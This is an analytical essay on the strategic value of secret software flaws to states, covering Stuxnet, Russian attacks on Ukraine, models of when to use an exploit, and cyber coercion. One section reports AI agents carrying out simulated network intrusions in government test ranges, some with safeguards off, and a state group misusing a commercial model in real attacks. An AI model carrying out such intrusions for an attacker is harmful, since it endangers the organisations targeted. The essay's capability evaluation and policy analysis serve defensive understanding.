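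Stuxnet may also be a poor guide because it is the operation that became widely known. *Researchers find malware that may have aimed to slow down Iran's nuclear* (Fountain, 2026) reports the recent discovery of another program, which altered mathematical calculations and was probably also aimed at Iran's nuclear work. According to the Hertie School, Lindsay now sees Stuxnet as one of a series of campaigns over two decades. Some of the others may have worked better because nobody noticed them, but an operation that failed unnoticed would be just as hard to find.

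## From a flaw to a strategic effect

Stuxnet was unusually elaborate, so generalizing from it may lead us to underestimate how much secret flaws matter. Premise 4 depends on how long the other stages take in more ordinary operations, and on how many of those stages AI also shortens.

### The work that follows discovery

More than 40 states have publicly set up a military cyber command, yet relatively few carry out attacks. Max Smeets, a researcher at ETH Zurich, wrote the book *No Shortcuts* to explain the gap. *Building a Cyber Force Is Even Harder Than You Thought* (Smeets, 2022) summarises the book's argument that people are the most important part of a cyber force, and that many of the people it needs aren't hackers.

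The hackers do most of the first stage. Vulnerability analysts find a flaw, and developers write an exploit that works reliably on the software versions the target runs. In the stockpile that Ablon and Bogart studied, the median exploit took 22 days to write. AI has already cut the time to a night or less in some cases.

Operators, the people who run the intrusion, then have to reach the right machine. They need servers and internet addresses to work from, which support staff help to arrange. These can be cheap. Smeets notes that the Russian group Fancy Bear spent a little over $95,000 on infrastructure to target people involved in the 2016 US election. Learning which machine matters is often harder. The British agency GCHQ keeps a database of computers used by engineers who run networks around the world, because those engineers can reach so much else. When GCHQ hacked Belgacom, a Belgian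 phone company whose customers included the European Commission, it went deeper into the company's systems in stages during 2010 and 2011. Some networks can't be reached from outside. At Natanz, a Dutch agent posing as a mechanic helped the Americans and Israelis.

Once inside, the attackers need a payload, the code that produces the intended effect. A payload that copies documents can be much the same for every victim, but one that damages a power grid has to fit that grid. In Hear This Idea's *Max Smeets on Barriers to Cyberweapons*, Smeets says that a team may need engineers who understand both how such systems work in general and how the target has set up its own. Matishak (2026) writes in *NSA revives 'Tailored Access Operations' name for elite hacking unit* that the NSA's hackers make tools to fit each target. The agency separated its developers from its operators in 2016 and reunited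 them in 2026. Former employees expected the reunion to speed up operations, which suggests that the separation had slowed them down.

Testers check whether the payload will do what its developers expect on equipment they have never touched. The computer security expert Dan Geer thinks this testing is harder than finding an exploitable flaw. A cyber range (a simulated network) may be enough to test a payload for office software, but Stuxnet's developers tested theirs on centrifuges that had belonged to Libya's ruler, Muammar Gaddafi.

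The operators also have to avoid detection throughout the operation, which can last years in espionage. Their control servers must look harmless, and experienced groups sometimes hack ordinary websites just to use as cover. In the experience of Matthew Monte, who worked in US intelligence, attackers spend a great deal of time building infrastructure and trying things that fail. He therefore rejects the common idea that an attacker only has to be right once.

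In any government with laws on cyber operations, lawyers review the plan. When US Cyber Command prepared Operation Glowing Symphony, its 2016 attack on the Islamic State's use of the internet, lawyers helped specify whom it would notify and who had to authorise each step. Until 2018 an American operation like Stuxnet needed the president's approval. German and Dutch cyber commands need a parliamentary mandate and can't operate in peacetime, which makes it hard to train staff or keep good ones. Legal limits can also lengthen the other stages. A review of *No Shortcuts* published by American University explains that states under tighter constraints tend to choose narrowly targeted operations, which require more knowledge of the target and more specialised tools.

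An operation that completes all these steps can still come at the wrong time. The attackers may have access in March but want the effect in October, by which time the target may have replaced the machine. Strategists also have to coordinate with other military units and allied governments, and decide what would count as success. Smeets gives the example of Cyber Command wiping an Iranian oil company's server without changing Iranian policy. An attack can also have effects beyond the systems the attackers reach. In 2021 criminals reached the billing system of Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company, but not the controls of its pipeline. The company then shut down the pipeline, partly because it feared the attack would spread.

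Espionage needs fewer of these stages than sabotage. It usually doesn't require engineers, a replica of a plant or a prediction of how machinery will respond. A supply of secret flaws should therefore be worth more for espionage than for sabotage.

### Two ways to measure the bottleneck

Suppose an operation takes 100 weeks, 20 of which go into finding the flaws. If AI finds them instantly, the operation still takes 80 weeks, and the holder saves only a fifth. In general, if discovery takes a fraction f of the time and becomes s times faster, the new duration is

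(1 − f) + f/s

of the old one. However large s becomes, the duration can't fall below 1 − f. Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law.

The calculation assumes that the stages happen one after another, once each. If analysts can look for flaws while colleagues study the target, discovery may not delay the operation, in which case speeding it up would save no time. But a patch can force the team to find a replacement flaw partway through. If that happened twice, at 20 weeks each time, the operation would take 140 weeks and instant discovery would save 60 of them, or 43%. Fast discovery is therefore more useful in long operations against targets that update often.

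The chance of success behaves similarly. If an operation has five stages that each succeed independently with probability 0.8, the whole operation succeeds with probability 0.8^5, or 33%. Perfecting one stage raises this to 0.8^4, or 41%, while improving all five to 0.9 raises it to 59%.

The gain from perfect exploits is much larger when exploits are the weakest stage, as may be the case for attacks on current phones. If the team had only a 0.2 chance of getting a working exploit and a 0.8 chance at each of the other four stages, it would succeed 8% of the time, and a guaranteed exploit would make success five times as likely. A large stockpile also allows more attempts. Three independent tries at 33% give a 70% chance that at least one works, although in practice a failed attempt may alert the target and spoil the next.

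### Speed, intensity and control

These models treat time and success as separate, but attackers can usually trade some of one for the other. Lennart Maschmeyer, also at ETH Zurich, built a theory on this trade-off in *The Subversive Trilemma* (2021), which argues that a cyber operation can't be fast, intense and well controlled all at once. Speed is the time from the start of the operation to its effect. Intensity combines the severity of the effect on each victim with the number of victims. Control covers both the hacked system and the consequences of manipulating it.

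The trade-offs between speed, effect and control come from relying on secret access to somebody else's system. A hurried team learns less about the system, so it makes more mistakes and is easier to detect. A larger effect requires access to more machines or more sensitive ones, and each additional machine increases the chance of detection. Greater control requires longer preparation or a smaller target. Maschmeyer concludes that most operations are too slow, too weak or too unreliable to change the balance of power.

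He tested this on five operations against Ukraine between 2014 and 2017. He attributes four of them to Sandworm, a hacking group in Russian military intelligence.

| Operation | Preparation | Effect | What limited it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Election commission, 2014 | 2–3 months | Disabled computers for up to 20 hours | Staff restored them from backups before the vote |
| Power grid, 2015 | 19 months | Cut power to 230,000 people for up to six hours | Staff switched to manual control |
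| Power grid in Kyiv, 2016 | 31 months | Cut power for 75 minutes | The most destructive part failed |
| NotPetya, 2017 | 6 months | Disabled perhaps 500,000 computers in Ukraine | Spread to 65 countries, including Russia |
| BadRabbit, 2017 | 12 months | Disrupted about 200 targets | Its developers had restricted its spread |

The 2015 attack on Ukraine's power grid took 19 months to prepare, and most of that time came after the attackers had reached the control systems. In May 2014 Sandworm sent employees of Ukrainian energy companies emails about the railways with a malicious attachment, and somebody opened one. Sandworm took another five months to reach the systems that control the grid. By October it was using a Windows zero-day against energy companies, and the security firm iSight publicly reported the flaw that month. The attackers then spent 14 months learning to operate the equipment.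 On 23 December 2015 they disconnected about 30 substations by typing in ordinary commands.

This case closely resembles the 100-week model. A better supply of flaws could have shortened only work that took at most five of the 19 months, so unlimited zero-days would have saved about a quarter of the time at best. The zero-day had also been public for over a year by the time of the blackout. The intrusion wasn't entirely secret either, because the companies had discovered it months earlier and done nothing.

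The Kyiv attack took another year, on top of the 19 months spent on the first attack. Sandworm developed a program that could in theory damage machinery by disabling protective relays, the devices that disconnect equipment before a fault destroys it. Smeets notes that the program relied on a known flaw in those relays. It sent its commands to the wrong addresses because Sandworm had missed that the equipment read addresses in reverse order. Having a secret flaw would not have prevented this mistake, but a realistic test might have revealed it.

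NotPetya was the only one of the five to have a measurable economic effect, lowering Ukraine's output by about 0.5% in 2017. Maschmeyer argues that it reached this scale because the attackers lost control of it. The attack also led to American sanctions, and Ukraine kept moving towards the European Union.

Five cases can't establish a general law, and some of them fit the theory only loosely. Maschmeyer counts BadRabbit as well controlled, although 65% of its victims were in Russia. He argues, in effect, that the important targets were all Ukrainian. The Kyiv attack had by far the longest preparation and still went wrong. The theory can explain this by the attack's ambition, but if slow operations can fail from too much intensity and fast ones from too little time, it is hard to say beforehand which failures would count against the theory. Maschmeyer accepts that an operation that scored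 highly on speed, intensity and control would count against it.

Healey (2022), in *Cyber Operations and Maschmeyer’s “Subversion Trilemma”*, agrees that the trade-offs are real but thinks they apply to almost any military operation, including the bombing of Germany in the Second World War. He would add secrecy as a fourth variable, since attackers choose how much of it they want. The Chinese hackers who broke into more than 30,000 Microsoft Exchange servers in 2021 cared little about being noticed, so they could act faster and on a larger scale.

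His more serious objection is that the theory treats operations separately. Some attacks reach many victims through one shared weakness. Russian intelligence tampered with updates from the software company SolarWinds, which gave it access to 18,000 organisations, and exploited more than a hundred of them. Many small operations may also have a combined effect that none achieves alone. And states may have held back because the stakes were not high, in which case the record from quieter years would understate what they can do.

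Maschmeyer's reply, *The Subversive Trilemma in Cyber Conflict and Beyond* (2022), maintained that cyber operations tend to become less effective the more important and urgent the goal is. That may be compatible with Healey's examples. SolarWinds was espionage, without a deadline or a physical effect, and nobody has shown that Russia could have used the same access for a decisive attack on a chosen day. For a stockpile, the objection about shared weaknesses matters most, because a zero-day in widely used software can allow one attack to reach thousands of victims.

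### The stages AI also shortens

The two models give a fairly low ceiling on what AI adds by finding flaws, but AI agents can now also carry out much of an intrusion. The best public measurements of this ability come from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models. It builds cyber ranges and lets an agent attack them without human help.

One range, "The Last Ones", simulates a 32-step attack on a small company, from exploring the network to taking it over. AISI estimated that a person would need about 20 hours to finish it. In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to do so, succeeding in three of ten attempts and completing 22 steps on average, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test*. The following month, AISI reported that a newer version of the model had finished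 in six of ten attempts. The newer version also solved "Cooling Tower", a simulated attack on an industrial control system, in three of ten attempts.

More computing power also helps. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network and a seven-step attack on a simulated industrial one. Performance rose by roughly the same amount each time the researchers multiplied the computing budget by a given factor, with no sign of levelling off. A state with ten times the computing budget would therefore get further with the same model.

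Those first ranges were easy in that the attacker started inside the network and, as AISI acknowledged, faced no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. The institute has since built harder ones with advice from the National Cyber Security Centre. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls and no planted route for the attacker to find. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that these two OpenAI models solved it in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

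Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, the fastest in about five hours. That run used an estimated $50 of computing. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that OpenAI's safeguards were off, that a setup error gave the model a head start and that no security team was watching. The lack of a security team matters most here, because it makes the test weak evidence that AI can stay hidden from people looking for it. The test is still good evidence that AI shortens the work of moving through a network.

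Real products remain harder than simulated networks. The security company Irregular gave GPT-6 Astra 226 tasks against current software and hardware, again with no planted flaws. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86, up from 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any task in the hardest category, which may include the targets that a state most wants to enter.

States have begun to use such agents in real intrusions, though the public evidence is thin. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its Claude model to attack about 30 organisations, with people stepping in only at a few important decisions. A few of the intrusions succeeded. Anthropic was well placed to know because it could see the group's requests to its model, but outsiders can't check most of its account. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) adds that suspected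 Chinese hackers reportedly used autonomous tools against several government organisations in an unnamed Asian country in August 2026. This claim deserves less weight because Booz Allen sells cyber services to the US government and is relaying a second-hand report.

Not all automation is AI. In October the NSA (2026) and the FBI made no mention of AI when they described Chinese government-linked hackers who combine automated and hands-on tools with support from a private company, Integrity Technology Group.

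Suppose that in the 100-week operation, discovery takes 20 weeks, and writing exploits, moving through networks and programming the payload take another 30. If AI cut those 50 weeks to five, the operation would take 55 weeks. That would save 45% of the original time, compared with at most 20% from speeding up discovery alone. The remaining 50 weeks would make up about nine-tenths of the new total.

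Learning about the target would probably take up much of that time. An agent can read ten thousand stolen engineering documents in an afternoon, but someone has to steal the right ones, and plants often differ from their drawings. Cooling Tower shows that a model can attack a simulated control system, but not that it could predict how a particular, badly maintained turbine would respond. Sabotage may still require a physical replica, and rotors don't wear out any faster than they did in 2009.

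Approval and timing depend on people. AI could help lawyers draft their reviews, but a minister who worries about starting a war won't decide faster because the exploit was ready sooner. If AI agents make operations cheap, governments may have more proposals than officials can examine, and might loosen the rules in response. Judging whether an operation worked will also stay slow when its purpose is to change a rival's behaviour.

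Healey criticizes the trilemma, but he expects that even with AI it will remain hard to carry out long intrusions that steal precise information from determined defenders. NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) judges that AI is highly likely to make attackers faster and more efficient but unlikely to change what they want.

Much depends on whether defenders can use AI to detect intruders. Maschmeyer thought in 2021 that better detection would cancel out many of the attackers' gains. Dave Chismon of the National Cyber Security Centre is less hopeful, warning that defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers can (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*).

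### Getting in without a zero-day

Many attackers don't need secret flaws. Rob Joyce, who ran the NSA's hacking unit, told a conference in 2016 that in any large network "persistence and focus will get you in" without a zero-day. He said other routes were easier, less risky and often more productive. Joyce had an interest in playing down the NSA's stockpile, but his claim fits what investigators have since learned about other countries' hackers.

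Volt Typhoon, a group the United States attributes to the Chinese state, is the most important example. In February 2024, US agencies and several allies said it had entered the networks of American communications, energy, transport and water organisations, and had kept access to some of them for at least five years. It often got in through known flaws in firewalls and other equipment at the edge of a network. Once inside, it used stolen passwords and the administrative tools that come with Windows. Security staff call this "living off the land", and it is hard to detect because the intruder's commands look like an administrator's.

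The agencies concluded that the group was preparing to disrupt these services in a crisis. If so, it came close to what premise 4 describes, mostly without using secret flaws. It sometimes used zero-days, including one that researchers found in 2024 in software for managing internet providers' networks. As far as the public knows, it had not shut anything down. This is good evidence that a patient state can get access with N-days, but not that it could produce a large effect on demand.

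AI agents have relied on simple methods too. In *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, Martin (2026) notes that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security tests in the summer of 2026, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed passwords. In November the National Cyber Security Centre described a marked rise since September in attacks that used AI. According to Martin, none of the weaknesses involved was new.

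VulnCheck's finding that attackers were no more likely to exploit AI-found flaws than other flaws is based on few exploited flaws. VulnCheck identified 1,061 AI-found flaws disclosed in the first half of 2026 and knew of attacks on 14 of them, or 1.3%, CyberScoop reported. With so few cases, the underlying rate could plausibly be from 0.7% to 2.2%, so VulnCheck could have missed a moderate difference. The largest AI search programmes also began only in April and May.

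The average time from a flaw's publication to its exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026. But as late as November, British officials had not seen exploitation rise to match the record number of flaws being found, according to *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026).

These figures suggest that a shortage of flaws doesn't hold most attackers back. They are much weaker evidence about a secret stockpile, because VulnCheck's sample contains only disclosed flaws. A shortage of zero-days may still limit attacks on a few well-defended targets, even if it doesn't limit attacks on a water company with an old firewall.

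### Cyber operations in Venezuela and Iran

States used cyber operations for higher stakes in 2026, but the evidence is much poorer than for Stuxnet or Ukraine. On 3 January, American forces captured President Nicolás Maduro in Caracas. President Trump said that the city's lights had largely gone out because of "a certain expertise that we have". General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, named Cyber Command among the organisations that had helped clear a path for the helicopters. Unnamed officials later told The New York Times that a cyberattack had cut the power.

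Cyber Command's involvement is well sourced, since a senior officer described it on the record. The evidence that hackers caused the blackout is weaker. It consists of statements by anonymous officials and a boast, all from people with reason to advertise American skill. American aircraft were also bombing sites around the city that night, so physical damage could explain part of the outage. No independent investigator has published an analysis of the grid's computers, and no public evidence shows whether the attackers used a zero-day, a known flaw or somebody's password.

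Healey describes a similar American plan from years earlier, Nitro Zeus, which would have used hacking to disrupt Iran's air defences on the morning of a larger attack. When the United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026, Caine said that Cyber Command and Space Command had acted first, to interfere with Iran's ability to see, communicate and respond. He didn't say which systems they had disrupted or for how long. Missiles hit the same radars and command posts within hours, so outsiders can't separate the effect of the hacking from that of the strikes.

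The Financial Times gave a more specific account of espionage before the war. Its sources, again anonymous, said Israel had been able to access most of Tehran's traffic cameras for years and had used them to learn the routines of the guards around the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, whom Israel killed on the first day of the war. Israel had many other ways of watching him. If the account is right, hacking contributed to one of the largest strategic effects on record, but only because Israel also had analysts to interpret the pictures and aircraft to act on them.

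## When a secret exploit is worth using, and whether it can threaten

If Israel did watch Tehran through its traffic cameras, the access was useful for years because Iran didn't know about it. A spy gains a little from an exploit every day until somebody notices. A saboteur often needs secrecy only until the attack. Coercion means changing what a rival does by making it fear an attack, so the rival has to believe that a working exploit exists before anybody uses it.

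Spies and saboteurs mainly have to decide when to use an exploit, since using it may reveal it. Anyone who wants to threaten a rival with an exploit has to convince the rival that it exists without revealing how to stop it.

### Choosing the moment

*Timing of cyber conflict* (Axelrod and Iliev, 2014) presents a simple mathematical model of when to use an exploit. In each period, such as a year, the stakes, s, are what the holder would gain by using the exploit then. The holder knows the current stakes and how often high and low stakes tend to occur, but not what the stakes will be in the next period.

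An exploit's stealth, S, is the chance that it will still work next year if the holder uses it now. Its persistence, P, is the chance that it will still work next year if the holder doesn't use it now. The discount factor, w, accounts for people valuing a gain next year less than the same gain today. V is the value of holding a working exploit at the start of a year, before the stakes are known.

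A holder who uses the exploit gets s now and has a chance S of keeping it, which is worth s + wSV altogether. Waiting is worth wPV. The holder should therefore use the exploit when

s ≥ w(P − S)V.

The right-hand side is the future value the holder gives up by using the exploit now. It is large when use is likely to expose an exploit that would otherwise have remained usable.

V depends in turn on how the holder plans to behave. Suppose the holder uses the exploit whenever the stakes reach some threshold. If q is the chance of that happening in a given year, and G is the average stakes in the years when it does, then

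V = qG / [1 − wP + qw(P − S)].

The best threshold is the one that gives the highest V.

For example, suppose a fair die sets the stakes each year, with w = 0.9 and S = 0.3. The table gives V for each threshold, first for an exploit with a 90% chance of surviving a year unused and then for one with a 50% chance.

| Use the exploit on a roll of at least | V if P = 0.9 | V if P = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
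| 1 | 4.79 | 4.79 |
| 2 | 5.21 | 4.76 |
| 3 | 5.45 | 4.48 |
| 4 | 5.43 | 3.91 |
| 5 | 4.95 | 3.01 |
| 6 | 3.57 | 1.72 |

When P is 0.9, the holder does best by waiting for a roll of 3 or more. The inequality gives the same answer, since the cut-off is 0.9 × 0.6 × 5.45, or about 2.95. When P is 0.5, the cut-off is 0.9 × 0.2 × 4.79, or about 0.86. Every roll is higher than that, so the holder should use the exploit at once.

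A die makes high and low stakes equally common, but Axelrod and Iliev point out that the most important events in international affairs matter far more than typical ones. They suggest doubling the payoff with each face of the die, so that the stakes are 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32. The holder should then wait for a 16 when P is 0.9 and for a 4 when P is 0.5, so even a short-lived exploit is worth holding back when the stakes are lowest.

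If the stakes never change, the holder gains nothing by waiting and should use the exploit as soon as possible and keep using it for as long as possible. Thieves who steal credit card numbers and spies who read a ministry's email every day are in roughly this position. A saboteur who wants to cut a rival's power during a war has much more reason to wait.

The case studies in the paper are less convincing than the mathematics. Axelrod and Iliev say that Stuxnet had low persistence because it depended on four zero-days, and that the stakes were very high, so its developers were right to use it quickly. Iran's 2012 attack on the oil company Saudi Aramco hit 30,000 workstations and was noticed promptly. They say Iran must have thought the stakes were high enough to justify haste. They criticise only one decision, China's halt of rare-earth exports to Japan in 2010, which wasn't a cyber operation.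 Because they estimate the stakes and the probabilities after the event, they could make the model fit almost any choice. The model explains the trade-off well but is weak evidence that governments reason this way.

### If unused exploits don't last

Judging by studies of rediscovery, P for a typical held flaw was probably between 0.8 and 0.95 before AI. Axelrod and Iliev predicted in 2014 that if people put more effort into finding flaws, P would fall, holders would use their exploits sooner and at lower stakes, and the price of an exploit would drop. AI search increases that effort much more than the growing market they had in mind.

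In the die example, lowering P from 0.9 to 0.5 reduces the exploit's value by only 12%, from 5.45 to 4.79, because the holder adapts by using it immediately. But a government saving the exploit for a war, and so using it only on a 6, loses more than half of the exploit's value. AI should therefore weaken the case for saving exploits for later more than the case for having them.

*Will intelligence agencies and hackers be incentivized to burn their stockpiled 0-days*, a 2026 forum post by someone who admits to little background in security, asks whether holders would now rush to use their zero-days before AI searches exposed them. It also gives sensible reasons why they might not. For example, AI might not find the flaws that skilled people found, or an important use might be worth waiting for despite the risk of exposure.

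The public record doesn't settle whether holders are emptying their stockpiles. Google counted a modest rise in zero-day attacks in 2026, which could mean either that they were or that attackers were finding more flaws. The count might also miss an agency that quietly used its exploits for espionage.

AI could also lower S by helping defenders notice attacks. This would favor waiting, because using an exploit would become riskier. If P is 0.5 but S falls from 0.3 to 0.1, the holder in the die example should pass up a roll of 1. The pressure to act early is strongest when AI finds unused flaws quickly but does little to expose attacks.

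This pressure would be most dangerous in a crisis. Suppose a government expects a software maker to patch its best exploit next week, while its diplomats are still negotiating. It has to attack now or risk having nothing to attack with. If its rival is in the same position, each has more reason to fear that the other will attack first. The die example leaves this out because it has no opponent who can retaliate. Axelrod and Iliev acknowledge that a fuller treatment would need two sides that can both attack.

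Borghard and Lonergan (2019) argued in *Cyber Operations as Imperfect Tools of Escalation* that people exaggerated the danger of escalation because cyber operations are poor tools for escalating a conflict. This would explain why cyber escalation hadn't yet happened. That record is reassuring, but it comes from years when a government could usually expect an unused exploit to last.

### If another exploit is cheap

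The holder in the timing model has one exploit and can't get another, which was a reasonable simplification when finding a flaw took an expert months. According to *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, an IAPS policy paper, reports of AI-found flaws stayed in single or double digits through most of 2025, then surged in 2026.

Suppose the holder can replace a lost exploit before the next year at a cost of c, measured in the same units as the stakes. Losing the exploit then costs c instead of V, as long as c is the smaller of the two, and the rule becomes

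s ≥ w(P − S)c.

If P is 0.9 and a replacement costs 1, the cut-off is 0.54, so the holder should use the exploit on any roll, even though the exploit would probably have lasted for years. If a replacement costs 5, the cut-off is 2.7 and the holder should still wait for a roll of 3 or higher.

A short shelf life and easy replacement therefore both make early use more likely, but for different reasons. A government whose only good exploit is about to stop working may attack because it will soon be unable to. If it could replace the exploit within days, it would lose little by either attacking or waiting, so its choice should depend mostly on what it would gain today and on political consequences such as retaliation. The die analogy also leaves out these consequences, because every roll is a gain.

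Replacement is easy only for the parts of an attack that AI can supply. Axelrod and Iliev apply their model to everything needed to exploit a particular target, which may include several zero-days and an insider. At Natanz, replacing the Windows flaws would have been easier than replacing the test cascade or the spies. Replacement is therefore easier in espionage against ordinary office networks than in sabotage at a specialised plant.

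A secret stockpile can fail when its holder most needs it. If the target gets an equally good AI model and searches its own software, the holder may lose its exploits in the same month that replacements become expensive.

### Why a secret makes a poor threat

Neuman and Poznansky (2016), in *Swaggering in Cyberspace*, explain that the target of a threat has to judge both how much harm the other side could do and whether it would follow through. Governments parade missiles and publicise weapons tests to show how much harm they could do, but they can't easily display a zero-day.

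If a state tells a rival that it can switch off the rival's power grid through a flaw in a certain make of controller, the rival's engineers can disconnect or repair those controllers. If it says only that it could do something terrible to the grid, the threat is hard to believe, because a government with no exploits could say the same. *Thermonuclear Cyberwar* (Gartzke and Lindsay, 2016) calls this the cyber commitment problem and concludes that cyber operations are much better suited for "winning than warning". Nuclear weapons are better suited for warning, because a state can advertise its arsenal and still use it. Knowing how many missiles a rival has does little to stop them.

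Ransomware criminals don't have to convince victims that they can do harm, because they lock the victim's files first and then sell the means of unlocking them. A state could try something similar by causing a blackout and refusing to end it until its rival gave way. The damage would have to last, though, unlike the 2015 blackout in Ukraine.

A rival may believe a threat and still not be deterred. Libicki (2018) argues in *Expectations of Cyber Deterrence* that cyberattacks have unusually uncertain effects, and that leaders tempted by aggression tend to be optimists. A punishment certain to inflict a loss of 10 should deter a leader who would gain 8 from invading a neighbour. A cyberattack with a 50% chance of inflicting a loss of 20 has the same average effect, but if the leader persuades himself that the chance is only 25%, he expects to lose 5 and invades.

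The punishment also has to fit the offence. Libicki thinks few offences call for a cyberattack, because it will often look too weak to matter or too harsh to carry out. He adds that a government that keeps talking about cyber retaliation may convince its rival that it has ruled out something worse, such as bombing, which could make the rival less afraid.

### Demonstrations

One obvious reply is to show the rival what an exploit can do. A 2013 RAND paper by Libicki considered breaking into a rival's system and leaving a calling card, according to ClearanceJobs' *Hacking for Changing* (2013). The rival would find this hard to dismiss as a bluff, provided the technicians who found the card told their leaders. But the card would prove only that the intruder got in that day, not that the intruder could get in again or could have done serious damage.

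Neuman and Poznansky propose that a coercer give up one zero-day by privately sending a rival's leaders its demand and the details of a flaw in their own systems. The rival can patch that flaw, but it should infer that the coercer has others at least as good. Sacrificing something valuable also suggests that the coercer is serious, and giving up a more dangerous flaw suggests that it has more at stake. Because the exchange is private, the rival can back down without public humiliation.

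They acknowledge that the method has risks. Several exploits may rely on the same way in, so revealing one flaw could ruin others, and the rival may misunderstand the message. They also expect the method to work only for limited demands, and write that the United States, for example, wouldn't give up Hawaii to avoid a blackout.

AI makes this kind of demonstration cheaper but harder to interpret. If the sender can find another flaw for a few thousand dollars, giving one up is weak evidence of its resolve. If the rival's own AI model can find the same flaw, disclosing it is also weak evidence of the sender's skill. The most impressive disclosure would be a serious flaw that no generally available model could find even after many attempts, but a holder would least want to lose such a flaw.

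A holder could in principle show that it knew of many flaws while revealing only a few. It might write descriptions of 100 flaws, send the rival a hash of each (Anthropic publishes hashes like these) and let the rival choose any five to see in full. If half the descriptions were worthless, five chosen at random would all be genuine only about 3% of the time, so five genuine ones would be strong evidence that most of the rest were genuine too. The rival would still not know whether the sender had working exploits or could reach the machines that mattered. The rival would also learn something about which programs the sender had been searching, and could search them itself.

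Healey (2023) replies differently in *The Lingering Power of Cyber Brandishing*, arguing that a revealed exploit keeps much of its force because people patch slowly. Developers took two weeks to fix Log4Shell, the severe 2021 flaw in Log4j, and nearly a year later at least a quarter of Log4j downloads were still of vulnerable versions. He also cites an analysis of 5.2 million attempted exploits, in which 66% used flaws that were at least five years old. A crisis may be over in days, so an exploit used as a threat doesn't have to keep working for long.

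This is a good objection to the claim that revealing an exploit makes it useless at once, but most of the figures describe ordinary computer owners whom nobody had threatened. A ministry that has just received a threat has a strong reason to patch the machine that night or unplug it. Healey accepts that threats lose their force fastest against a narrow, well-defended target, though he thinks even these targets need days or weeks to expel an intruder. His argument works best for a threat against thousands of organisations at once, such as small water companies. But if the demonstration is public, criminals can use the flaw against the same companies and against the coercer's own companies.

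### Reputation

A state with a reputation for hacking may not need to demonstrate an exploit to make a threat credible. President Biden warned President Putin that the United States had significant cyber capability, and added that Putin "does not know exactly what it is". Few people would have thought he was bluffing, because Stuxnet and the documents leaked by the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden had already made American capabilities look impressive. President Trump's remark about American "expertise" after a blackout in Caracas may have had a similar effect, whatever caused the blackout.

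Gartzke and Lindsay agree that a reputation for being good at hacking may discourage serious attacks in general. It is less useful for backing a particular demand, since a skilled attacker may not have a way into a particular country's grid. Libicki points out that attackers can't be sure they have one until they have tried to get in.

States can also try to build a reputation by setting up visible institutions. *Deterrence in the Cyber Realm* (Kostyuk 2021) formally models public efforts to signal cyber strength. In the model, these efforts deter only adversaries that are sensitive to the costs the institutions create. Both weak and strong states overspend on them, the weak to look strong and the strong to avoid being mistaken for weak states that are pretending. This leaves them all with less real capability than they could have had, which might help explain why so many states have announced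 cyber commands and so few seem to use them.

Welburn, Grana and Schwindt (2019) start from an even harder case, where a defender can signal its capability only through claims that anyone can make and nobody can check. A rival therefore has good reason to look at the defender's interests and past behaviour as well.

The Stimson Center (2025) calls cyber deterrence primarily "a question of political resolve", not of technology. *Deterrence and Dissuasion in Cyberspace* notes that a government can also threaten to punish a cyberattack by means outside cyberspace. On this view, a state doesn't need a stockpile to deter many attacks, because it can threaten sanctions or air strikes, and it would struggle to deter anyone with a stockpile alone.

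### What to conceal and what to reveal

States had to decide whether to reveal secret capabilities long before they had exploits. Green and Long (2020) argue in *Conceal or Reveal?* that a state is more willing to reveal a capability if it has other ways of doing the same job and if the rival would find it hard to respond.

American efforts to track Soviet missile submarines illustrate both points. Long describes them in International Security's podcast interview *Concealing and Revealing Clandestine Military Capabilities* (2021). In the 1960s the United States kept its tracking ability secret because it had no good substitute and thought the Soviets could easily counter it. The spy John Walker gave the secret away, and the Soviets responded by building longer-range missiles and keeping their submarines closer to home. By the 1980s American officials were talking openly about what they could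 do. They had become confident that the Soviets couldn't build truly quiet submarines even if they knew they had to, and hoped to convince the Soviets that the competition was too hard to win.

On this account, a typical zero-day is a poor one to reveal, because the software's maker may be able to fix it by changing a few lines of code. AI weakens one reason for secrecy, since a holder with many similar exploits can lose one and still have others, but it doesn't necessarily make the flaw harder to fix. The best exploits to reveal would be plentiful ones against equipment that owners can't quickly update, such as old industrial controllers.

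A state can sometimes reveal a capability while hiding how it works. Green and Long (2017) say in *Invisible Doomsday Machines* that in the 1980s the United States apparently let the Soviets learn that its stealth aircraft worked, while misleading them about the technology. Similarly, a hacker could show a rival a document from the rival's own network without explaining how it got out. The rival would then start looking for the vulnerability, and might soon find it with a good AI model.

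Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, likewise suggests revealing what a force can do while withholding the technical details. He adds that extreme secrecy has a military drawback, because a weapon that nobody has practised with under realistic conditions may perform worse than expected in war. An exploit that has sat unused in a stockpile for five years has the same problem.

A government may find it easier to reveal that it can find flaws than to reveal any particular flaw. It could show that its AI model had found serious flaws in software a rival didn't use, and report them all to the makers. The rival would learn that the model could probably find flaws in the rival's systems too, but it would have no particular flaw to patch. To protect itself, it would have to search all its important software with a comparable model and repair what it found, which could take years. Anthropic's announcement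 in April 2026 provided this kind of evidence about its model, although the company's purpose was defensive.

Such a threat would still be vague about what the government could do to any given target, and it would encourage every rival to start searching. It would also lose force as other models caught up, perhaps within months. Long argues that a rival that backs down in a crisis after seeing a secret capability can fix its weaknesses and raise the dispute again two years later, so revealing the capability is worth most if it wins something the rival can't easily take back, such as a signed border settlement.

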